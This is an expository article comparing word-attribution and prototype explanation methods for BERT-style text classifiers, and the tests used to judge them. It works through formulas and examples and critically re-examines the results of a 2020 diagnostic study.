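# Comparisons of explanation methods for Transformer language models

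## How word-attribution and prototype explanations work and how they are tested

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many current classifiers are Transformers, neural networks of the same general design as those behind chatbots. They return a label and a probability but no reason for the prediction, so explanation methods try to supply one. Attribution methods score each word by its contribution to the prediction. Prototype models justify a prediction by showing training texts that resemble the new one.

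Word scores can expose flaws that are not visible from accuracy alone. In an early example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly, but word scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

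That classifier was not a Transformer, and large language models can now classify text by writing out an answer. Smaller dedicated classifiers are still used because they are fast and cheap. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a specialised model makes a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large generative model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These gaps vary considerably with model size and hardware.

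### From tokens to class probabilities

Most comparisons of explanation methods use BERT or one of its descendants. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). It needs only one additional layer to become a classifier.

The process begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token receives a vector called its embedding, with 768 numbers in the smaller standard version, BERT-base. A stack of 12 layers then recomputes these vectors one layer at a time. The central operation in each layer is self-attention, which builds a new vector for token $i$ as a weighted average over all the tokens $j$ in the text. The weights are

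$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from tokens $i$ and $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each. Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. BERT-base computes 12 such averages, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

A special marker token stands at the start of every text, and its vector after the last layer, $h$, serves as the summary of the whole. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the final step as

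$$p(c \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class. The numbers in $Wh$, before softmax, are the logits. Fine-tuning adjusts $W$ and all of BERT's own parameters together, so as to raise the probability of the correct label on the training texts. Because every layer mixes every token with every other, the summary vector contains no separate compartment for each word from which one could read off its share.

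### Scores from gradients

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for the class being explained, and let $\phi_i$ be the score an attribution method gives token $i$. The attribution methods here are post hoc, meaning that they work on models that are already trained (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*).

The plain gradient is the cheapest of them. It is the rate at which the output would change if one nudged the input slightly:

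$$g_{ik} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

where $x_{ik}$ is number $k$ in the embedding of token $i$. One backward pass through the network yields all the gradients. For BERT-base that means 768 of them per token, and a user wants one score per token, so some rule of aggregation has to follow. The mean keeps the sign, but large positive and negative values can cancel. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$, avoids the cancelling and loses the sign, so it can no longer separate words that speak for a class from words that speak against it. Two studies can therefore both report results for "the gradient" and have ranked different scores.

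Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the number it belongs to and adds up the products:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

For a linear model without a constant term, these scores add up exactly to the output. Transformers are far from linear, and both scores can suffer from saturation when applied to them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$, where the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034. Gradient times input is also 0.034, so both scores are close to zero for a feature responsible for the entire output. The same may happen when a classifier already gives its label a very high probability.

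Integrated Gradients is a remedy that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, d\alpha$$

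In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. On the saturated curve above, with a baseline of 0, the method returns the full 0.993. This illustrates a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. Summing the 768 values of each token preserves completeness, but taking their L2 norm does not.

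The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros, but other choices are possible, and the choice affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey show this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets one half. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because the baseline $(0, 0)$ has neither feature, while $(1, 0)$ already has the first, so only the second changes.

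### Scores from deleting words

Another approach avoids gradients and changes the text itself. Occlusion removes one token, or puts a neutral one in its place, and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } i})$$

Occlusion needs one run of the classifier for each token, plus one for the intact text. Its weakness is that it measures each token's effect only when all the other tokens are present.

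The Shapley value considers every possible company. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

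The bracket on the right is the amount by which adding token $i$ to the tokens in $S$ raises the output. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ when all tokens are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount a token adds to the output over all possible orders.

Take a classifier that detects negative film reviews, and a review with two negative words, "dull" and "awful". Suppose the remaining words always stay in place, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

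| Negative words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| dull and awful | 0.98 |
| dull only | 0.95 |
| awful only | 0.95 |
| neither | 0.05 |

Occlusion deletes "dull" and leaves "awful" in place. The output falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so the score of "dull" is

$$0.98 - 0.95 = 0.03$$

and "awful" gets the same. For the Shapley value there are two orders of arrival. If "dull" comes first, it raises the output from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of 0.90. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.95 to 0.98, a gain of 0.03. The average is

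$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 - 0.95) = 0.45 + 0.015 = 0.465$$

and again "awful" gets the same by symmetry. The two Shapley values add up to 0.93, which is exactly the difference between 0.98 and 0.05. The two occlusion scores add up to 0.06 and leave 0.87 of that difference unassigned.

Both numbers are correct. The 0.03 is how much the probability would drop if the author deleted only "dull", which is what someone needs to know to tell whether a small edit would change the verdict. The 0.465 is the word's share of the gap between a review with both words and a review with neither, which better explains why the review counts as negative at all. The 0.03 is small because "dull" is redundant when the other word is present, so it doesn't show that "dull" is unimportant.

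Words that work only in combination produce the opposite distortion. In $f = x_1 x_2$, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2 even though the output is only 1, while the Shapley values are one half each. Negation can behave this way, since "not" and "good" together mean something that neither means alone.

Computing exact Shapley values takes up to $2^n$ runs of the classifier. In the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues use, a tweet has 20.5 tokens on average and a film review 835. Twenty tokens already require about a million runs, and 835 are out of the question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offered approximations under the name SHAP. They also gave a reason to want Shapley values in the first place. Consider all explanations that take the form of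 a constant plus one score for each feature present. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together:

- The scores and the constant add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is present, its score does not go down.

The proof does not specify $v(S)$, which matters for text because the classifier still needs an input when a word is absent. One can delete the word, replace it with a mask, or average over words that might have appeared there. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the tokens in $S$, and then approximate it, commonly by treating the features as independent, although words in a sentence are not. The Shapley guarantee therefore covers how SHAP divides the total among the words, but the total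 itself depends on the convention chosen for absent words.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, also works by deletion. It trains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and note its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
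4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word. Its coefficients are the scores.

In a formula, with $z_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing, LIME looks for the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between copy and original (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ determines how fast the weight declines with distance. A limit on the number of words with a non-zero coefficient keeps the explanation short.

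The width $\sigma$ can determine the scores. If such a regression, with no limit on length, is fitted to the four versions of the review above with equal weights, each negative word gets 0.465, the Shapley value. If the version with neither word has a weight close to zero, each gets 0.03, the occlusion score. With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each version with one word missing and 0.1 for the version with neither, each gets 0.204.

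Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which the regression always returns Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. A copy with $s$ of its $n$ words present gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

For a text of 20 words, this weight is 0.05 for a copy with either one word missing or one word left, but about a millionth for one with ten words left. Nearly empty copies therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives the nearly empty ones the least weight.

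The results of every method in this group also depend on whether it explains the classifier's probabilities or its logits. Ribeiro and colleagues fit their linear model to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that logits would suit a linear model better, since both can take any value, but that the coefficients would then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the final decision. With the same classifier and two-word review, switching to logits raises the occlusion score to 0.95 and the Shapley value to 3.42, which takes occlusion from about 6% of the Shapley value to 28%.

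### Attention weights and relevance propagation

A Transformer computes attention weights anyway, so it is tempting to use them as an explanation. A common recipe takes the weights that lead from the marker token to every other token in one layer and averages them over the $H$ heads:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{\text{marker},\,i}$$

These scores are never negative and are the same whichever class is being explained. They also refer to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the network layer by layer to the tokens, under rules that keep the total constant.

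### Prototype layers

A prototype model replaces the last step of the classifier. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, describe one called Proto-Trex, and the general design is easy to follow from it. An encoder turns the text into a vector $e$. The prototype layer holds a small number of learned vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$, ten in their experiments, and measures how close $e$ is to each of them:

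$$s_j = -\lVert e - p_j \rVert_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j = \frac{e \cdot p_j}{\lVert e \rVert_2\,\lVert p_j \rVert_2}$$

The first expression is the distance with its sign reversed, and the second is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A final linear layer and softmax turn these similarities into class probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}_c\Bigl(\sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j\Bigr)$$

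Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the Proto-Trex training objective contains terms that pull prototypes towards training texts of their own class, push them away from texts of other classes and keep them apart from each other. Because a person cannot read a learned vector, Friedrich and colleagues move each prototype onto the vector of its nearest training text and then retrain the final layer to suit the new positions. The model can then display that text as the explanation.

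In one example, the input was a restaurant review that praised the good food and kind service. Each prototype's contribution to the prediction is its similarity to the input multiplied by its weight for the class. A prototype containing the words "Service was great and food was awesome" had a similarity of 0.84 and a weight of 3.04, so it contributed 2.55. The largest contribution came from a prototype about a hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay, which had a similarity of only 0.52 but a weight of 8.07. A third prototype had a similarity of 0.90 but contributed only 1.10. The training text that contributes most is therefore not always the one most similar to the input, and a display that ranks texts by similarity alone would be misleading.

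Moving prototypes onto real training texts does not always work. Friedrich and colleagues also built prototypes from short runs of words instead of whole sentences, and found this step unsuitable for them because a word's vector depends so heavily on its context. In that version, the user reads the nearest training text, which only approximates the learned vector that the model uses for comparison.

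Prototype explanations require a new model because the prototypes and their weights are parameters that the prediction depends on. Friedrich and colleagues optimise only these parts on top of a pre-trained encoder, but the result is still a different classifier, with its own accuracy and mistakes. It cannot explain the decisions of a classifier already in use. Integrated Gradients or LIME can, because they analyse the existing classifier without changing it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, make the same distinction between post hoc explanations, which an external method produces after the prediction, and built-in explanations, which arise together with it.

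Adding a prototype layer can lower a model's accuracy. With Sentence-BERT, an encoder for whole sentences, Friedrich and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.6% on Yelp reviews and from 84.4% to 73.2% on toxic comments. Accuracy rose with GPT-2 on Yelp, from 93.8% to 95.3%, and with BERT on film reviews, from 61.5% to 75.5%. The 61.5% baseline is suspiciously low, because DeYoung and colleagues had obtained an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 on film reviews with a BERT-based classifier. Some of the gains may therefore come from weak baselines, and the paper's conclusion that prototype networks perform on par with ordinary models deserves some caution.

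### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Lyu and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because it can hide a bias in the model while winning people's trust.

ERASER, the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, made two measures of faithfulness standard. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale, meaning the tokens that the explanation names as important. Then

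$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the rationale. A large drop is good because it means the prediction depended on those tokens. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale remains, and a small value is good. A negative value means the model became more confident without the rest of the text.

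The review with "dull" and "awful" shows why one of the two measures is not enough. If an explanation includes only "dull", deleting that word lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.03, which is poor comprehensiveness. If the other words are neutral, keeping only "dull" also lowers it by about 0.03, which is excellent sufficiency. An explanation that includes both words has a comprehensiveness of 0.93. The result therefore depends on how many tokens the test removes, even when the scores rank the words perfectly.

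Attribution methods score every token but do not set a cutoff for which tokens belong to the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues propose either keeping the top-scoring tokens up to the average length of human rationales in the dataset, or repeating the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaging the results. Atanasova and colleagues mask from 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, measure the classifier's performance on the whole test set at each step, and summarise the results by the area under the curve. Both teams include random scores for comparison, because deleting half of a text will impair most classifiers whichever half is deleted.

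Agreement with human rationales is a test of plausibility. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, and the test measures how much these overlap with the words the explanation selects. When the explanation selects a set of words, the measure is often token-level F1, which combines the share of selected words that the annotators marked with the share of marked words that the explanation selected. When the explanation ranks words, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve, and Atanasova and colleagues use the closely related mean average precision. Both measures rise when marked words receive higher scores than unmarked ones. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because annotators do not fully agree with each other. On film reviews, individual annotators reached a token F1 of 0.80 against the majority.

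ERASER's first results, from a 2019 BERT-based classifier, show how much the measures can diverge. The two tasks below are classifying the sentiment of film reviews and e-SNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The faithfulness figures are averages over the five deletion levels.

| Source of scores | Reviews: agreement (high is good) | Reviews: comprehensiveness (high is good) | Reviews: sufficiency (low is good) | e-SNLI: agreement | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
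|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention ranks first of the three methods in agreement with people but last in comprehensiveness. LIME ranks first in comprehensiveness but last in agreement, where it barely beats random scores. A study that measured only agreement would have recommended attention. On e-SNLI, LIME scores best on every measure, and the words with the highest attention weights were less sufficient than words picked at random. The comparison covered only three methods and left out Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. LIME may also have had an advantage, because it learns its scores from texts with missing words and the test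 consists of deleting words.

A more general problem with the deletion tests is that the output may drop simply because the damaged input is unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 about images with altered pixels. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or the explanation, so they argued for their method from axioms.

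Prototype explanations do not fit these formulas well, because a training text is not a selection of tokens from the input. Friedrich and colleagues did report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for Proto-Trex, but they removed the words that human annotators had marked. The comprehensiveness of 0.22 with Sentence-BERT therefore indicates that the classifier relies on much the same words as people do, not whether the displayed prototypes are faithful. In a more direct test of faithfulness, they removed the prototype with the largest contribution to each prediction and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% with Sentence-BERT, and from 84.6% to 49.9% with GPT-2, about the level of guessing between two classes. This shows that the prototypes take part in the decision, as the design guarantees, but it does not show whether a reader can tell from the displayed text what the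 encoder found similar about it.

### Stability and simulatability

Stability tests check whether similar cases receive similar explanations. One version, which Sarpong and Commey list as max-sensitivity, searches the neighbourhood of an input for the largest change in the scores:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(x) \rVert$$

For text, the neighbours might be copies of the sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. A low value is desirable unless the synonym changes what the classifier does, in which case the explanation should change too.

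Atanasova and colleagues train several copies of a classifier that differ only in their random starting point, and add copies with random weights. For pairs of copies given the same text, they compare the difference between the copies' internal activations with the difference between their explanations. A high rank correlation means that explanations differ more where activations differ more. A second test makes the same comparison between pairs of texts within one model. These tests are stricter than checking only that explanations stay the same, because a useless method that always gave the highest score to the first word of the text would pass that check.

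Simulatability brings in people again, though not to ask what they find convincing. Participants look at a text and predict what the classifier will output, some of them with the explanation and some without. The measure is

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

If people correctly guess a classifier's output for 70 out of 100 texts without an explanation and for 78 with one, the gain is 8 percentage points. Participants must predict the classifier's label rather than the true one, but the two match whenever the classifier is right. Someone who ignores the explanation and just labels the text will therefore do well if the classifier is accurate, so the texts it misclassifies are the most informative. The test does not require token scores, so researchers can use it to compare word highlights and prototypes on equal terms.

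## Three classification tasks and three network types: the 2020 diagnostic study

Before 2020, comparisons of explanation methods tended to hold the network, the dataset or the family of methods fixed, so their results were a poor guide to other settings. Atanasova and colleagues varied all three and concluded that gradient-based explanations are the best for every network and task they tried. Their detailed results support a narrower claim, because the ranking depends on how one turns gradients into a single score per word and on which of five tests one cares about.

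### Tasks, networks and methods

All three datasets contain human rationales. A sentence pair in e-SNLI has 27 tokens on average, of which annotators marked about 5. On average, they marked 56 tokens in each film review, which is far longer, and 10 in each tweet. e-SNLI has 549,367 training examples, the tweet dataset 21,983 and the film review dataset only 1,399. The film review test set has only 199 examples, so small differences on that task are unreliable.

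The networks were BERT-base and two older designs. A convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns in short runs of words, and an LSTM processes a text word by word while updating a memory. For each dataset, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random seeds and left five more untrained, with random weights. BERT was the best classifier on all three datasets, with F1 scores of 0.89 on e-SNLI, 0.86 on film reviews and 0.78 on tweets. The CNN scored 0.77, 0.77 and 0.73. The LSTM did about as well as the CNN except on film reviews, where it scored 0.57.

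Three of the explanation methods use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients wherever they pass through a ReLU, a common neural network unit that turns negative numbers into zero. The study tests each gradient method with two aggregation rules, the mean and the L2 norm. The other methods are occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random deletions. The study does not include Integrated Gradients, attention or relevance propagation.

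### The five properties

**Agreement with human rationales** uses mean average precision. For each text, one ranks the tokens by score, notes at every human-marked token what share of the tokens down to that point people had marked, and averages these shares. If the marked words are in positions 1 and 4, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = 0.75$$

Random scores get 0.297 on e-SNLI, 0.079 on film reviews and 0.573 on tweets, because annotators marked about half of each tweet but only 7% of each review. The values can therefore be compared within a task but not between tasks.

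The **faithfulness** test masks the top-scored tokens in steps of 10%. The paper's formula describes the area under the *drop* in performance, for which high values would be good. In the results, however, low values count as good, which fits the area under the performance curve itself. That area is roughly the average performance over all masking levels, in percent. It is small when masking only the few highest-scored tokens makes the classifier perform badly.

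**Confidence indication** asks whether one could tell from the word scores how sure the classifier was. Every token has one score for each class. For two classes, with $k$ the predicted class and $\phi_j^{(k)}$ the score of token $j$ for it, the study computes

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sum_j \left(\phi_j^{(k)} - \phi_j^{(\text{other})}\right)$$

With three classes, it uses the maximum, minimum and average of the differences instead. A logistic regression then predicts the classifier's probability from these distances, and the measure is the regression's mean absolute error. BERT is almost always confident, so a regression that ignored the word scores and always predicted high confidence would have a low error. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also report a version that repeats low-confidence examples until all confidence levels are equally common. The figures below come from that version.

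The remaining two properties are the stability tests described earlier. **Rationale consistency** compares two copies of a network, $s$ and $p$, on the same text $x_i$. With $A$ for the activations averaged over layers and neurons, it is the Spearman rank correlation, over all texts, between

$$\lvert A_s(x_i) - A_p(x_i) \rvert \quad \text{and} \quad \lvert \phi_s(x_i) - \phi_p(x_i) \rvert$$

**Dataset consistency** applies the same comparison to two texts within one network. Because there are so many possible pairs, the study uses the 2,000 pairs that share the most words and 2,000 random others.

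### The averaged scores

Atanasova and colleagues rescale each property to a range from 0 to 1 and average all five. For BERT, the results are:

| Source of scores | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
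| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

LIME is narrowly ahead on e-SNLI, and gradient methods lead on the other two tasks. Across all nine combinations of network and task, a gradient method comes first in seven. LIME comes first in the other two, the e-SNLI case above and the CNN on tweets.

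This way of counting favours gradients, because it compares the best of six gradient variants with a single version of every other method. The advantage does not disappear if one picks a variant in advance. Gradient times input with the L2 norm beats LIME in seven of the nine combinations, but with the mean it beats LIME in only three, none of them with BERT.

On the film reviews, occlusion and Shapley sampling both score below random, as do two gradient variants with the mean. Length probably explains part of this. Deleting one word out of 835 rarely changes the prediction, for the same reason that deleting "dull" changes little while "awful" is still there, so occlusion has almost nothing to measure. LIME and Shapley sampling have to estimate hundreds of scores from a limited number of altered copies. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) later tested LIME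 on long film reviews, where it found 44% of the decisive words in BERT's input with 100 copies and 70% with 1,000.

The way a method removes words may matter too. In the 2020 study, occlusion replaces each word with a zero, while the faithfulness test replaces words with a mask token, so the two represent missing words differently. In one test of LIME on short reviews, Bastings and colleagues found that precision fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when they used BERT's mask token instead of its token for unknown words.

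### Why the L2 norm makes such a difference

On tweets, gradient times input scores 0.307 with the mean and 0.754 with the L2 norm, even though the classifier and the gradients are the same. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. That cannot be the full explanation, because the plain gradient scores about the same with both.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) found the same pattern and offer a better explanation in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. Their plain-gradient method returns absolute values, so there are no opposite signs to cancel when taking the mean.

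The 2020 results provide a check of this explanation. Guided backpropagation changes gradients only at ReLUs, and BERT uses GELU, a smoother function, instead. With BERT, guided backpropagation should therefore produce exactly the plain gradients. Under the L2 norm, the two methods do have the same faithfulness on e-SNLI, 38.01. Under the mean, however, their averaged scores are 0.772 for the plain gradient and 0.468 for guided backpropagation. If both methods start from the same gradients and take a mean, the obvious remaining difference is the use of absolute values.

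Cancelling can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that embeddings had two numbers instead of 768, and that gradient times input gave 3 and −3 for token A and 0.5 and 0.5 for token B.

| | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0 | 4.24 |
| Token B | 0.5 | 0.71 |

In a linear model, the mean would be right because A's two effects do cancel. In BERT, the gradient describes only tiny changes to the embedding, so two large opposing effects may not cancel when the whole word is removed. The L2 norm ignores direction and measures how sensitive the output is to the token.

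The study's labels can be misleading here. For gradient times input, the mean is the usual sum of products divided by 768, so it ranks words the same way. The standard method is therefore the one that did so badly with BERT, and the version that did well is a variant whose scores no longer sum to a meaningful quantity.

Later experiments confirm the effect for BERT. When Zaman and Belinkov repeated the human-agreement test on e-SNLI, gradient times input scored 0.395 with the mean and 0.651 with the L2 norm. They also devised a test of faithfulness that avoids deleting words. They gave a multilingual classifier a sentence and its translation and checked whether corresponding words received similar scores. The rank correlation was 0.059 with the mean and 0.720 with the L2 norm.

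The translation test is somewhat suspect, however. Layer activation, which measures the strength of internal signals without using the prediction, came second with 0.697, ahead of the plain gradient at 0.566. A method that ignores the prediction can hardly explain it well, so the test seems to favor methods whose scores are merely stable across languages.

The experiment by Bastings and colleagues is more convincing because they knew the right answer. They inserted made-up tokens into real texts and let these tokens determine the label. BERT then classified nearly all such texts correctly, whereas a BERT trained on the original data got only 50%, so the classifier must have relied on the inserted tokens. An explanation method should rank them at the top. Over nine combinations of dataset and type of shortcut, the results for BERT were:

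| Method | Share of the top-ranked tokens that were inserted |
|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Gradient times input, standard version | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Gradient, mean with signs | 0.34 to 0.46 |

These figures come from a single training run per model, but the gap between the rules is far too large to be an accident. They also support the claim that a simple gradient can beat LIME on BERT, as long as one uses a norm.

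The two studies have conflicting results for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues found that standard gradient times input did better than the L2 gradient in seven of nine tests, while in the 2020 study the L2 gradient has the higher average on all three tasks. It is therefore not safe to choose a rule for one type of network based on results from another.

The ambiguity of "mean" has affected later work. According to Bastings and colleagues, a 2021 study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged signed gradients, citing Atanasova and colleagues' 2020 study for the choice, and found inserted words only 12 to 13% of the time. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also cites the 2020 study for the mean. The 2020 study's good result for the "mean gradient" almost certainly came from averaging absolute values.

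### What the average conceals

Averaging the five properties assumes that they are equally important and that a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. Someone who wants to find the words a classifier depends on has little use for an explanation that scores poorly on faithfulness and well on confidence indication. Splitting the average for BERT into its parts gives a much less uniform picture. The table compares the L2 version of gradient times input with LIME:

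| Property | e-SNLI: gradient | e-SNLI: LIME | Reviews: gradient | Reviews: LIME | Tweets: gradient | Tweets: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement (high is good) | 0.624 | 0.465 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.774 | 0.745 |
| Faithfulness (low is good) | 37.05 | 48.14 | 50.22 | 59.04 | 37.04 | 42.17 |
| Confidence indication, error (low is good) | 0.258 | 0.136 | 0.193 | 0.184 | 0.252 | 0.232 |
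| Rationale consistency (high is good) | 0.311 | 0.519 | 0.397 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Dataset consistency (high is good) | 0.399 | 0.372 | 0.028 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.413 |

The gradient method wins every comparison on human agreement and faithfulness, and LIME wins every comparison on confidence indication. Results on the two consistency tests are split. LIME ranks first on e-SNLI largely because of its confidence indication and rationale consistency scores, although its masking result there is clearly worse.

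Shapley sampling indicates confidence even better than LIME on film reviews, with an error of 0.120, and on tweets, with 0.169. Atanasova and colleagues expected this, because these methods compute their scores from changes in the classifier's confidence. The link is especially close for Shapley values, because their sum nearly gives the confidence that the regression has to predict.

The L2 norm has the opposite problem. It helps gradient methods find important words, but it discards the sign, which this test requires. In a two-class task the two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients differ only in sign. An L2 score based on probabilities is then identical for both classes, and the distance between the two scores, from which the regression is supposed to predict confidence, is zero.

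Atanasova and colleagues treat confidence indication as the only strong exception to the gradient methods' lead, and write that LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion do worse on all other properties. But this is inconsistent with the table, where LIME's rationale consistency on e-SNLI is 0.519, well above the best gradient result of 0.356. LIME also has the highest dataset consistency of any method on film reviews and tweets. A 2025 study that applies some of these measures to newer encoders favours LIME.

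The consistency tests are questionable on long texts. With BERT on film reviews, random scores have a dataset consistency of 0.127, higher than every method except LIME. With the CNN, random scores reach a rationale consistency of 0.426. Random scores contain no information about the network, so the correlation must come from something else, perhaps from text length affecting both distances. Together with the faithfulness results below, this helps explain why random scores average 0.517 on that task. The problem matters beyond this comparison because *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), a thesis that includes the study, also uses dataset consistency, faithfulness and confidence indication as training signals.

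Two of the detailed figures also look like errors. The faithfulness of Shapley sampling with BERT on e-SNLI is 56.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, identical to the entry for random scores. On the same task, the L2 versions of the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have dataset consistencies of 0.027 and 0.404, even though the two methods should produce the same word scores. Their five-property averages differ by only 0.001, so the 0.027 is probably a misprint.

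A simpler argument for gradients is that they take less computation. For BERT on film reviews, LIME took about 750 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Shapley sampling about 4,500 times as much. On the short sentence pairs of e-SNLI, the factors were 4 and 330. The paper's absolute computation counts are implausibly low for a network with 110 million parameters, so only these ratios are useful.

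### Faithfulness without human agreement, and the reverse

Atanasova and colleagues also found that high faithfulness does not reliably mean high agreement with people, and they warn against using one to estimate the other. Part of their evidence is that the CNN had the best faithfulness scores for seven of the nine methods, while explanations of BERT generally agreed more with the annotators. They suggest that explanations are more faithful for simpler networks.

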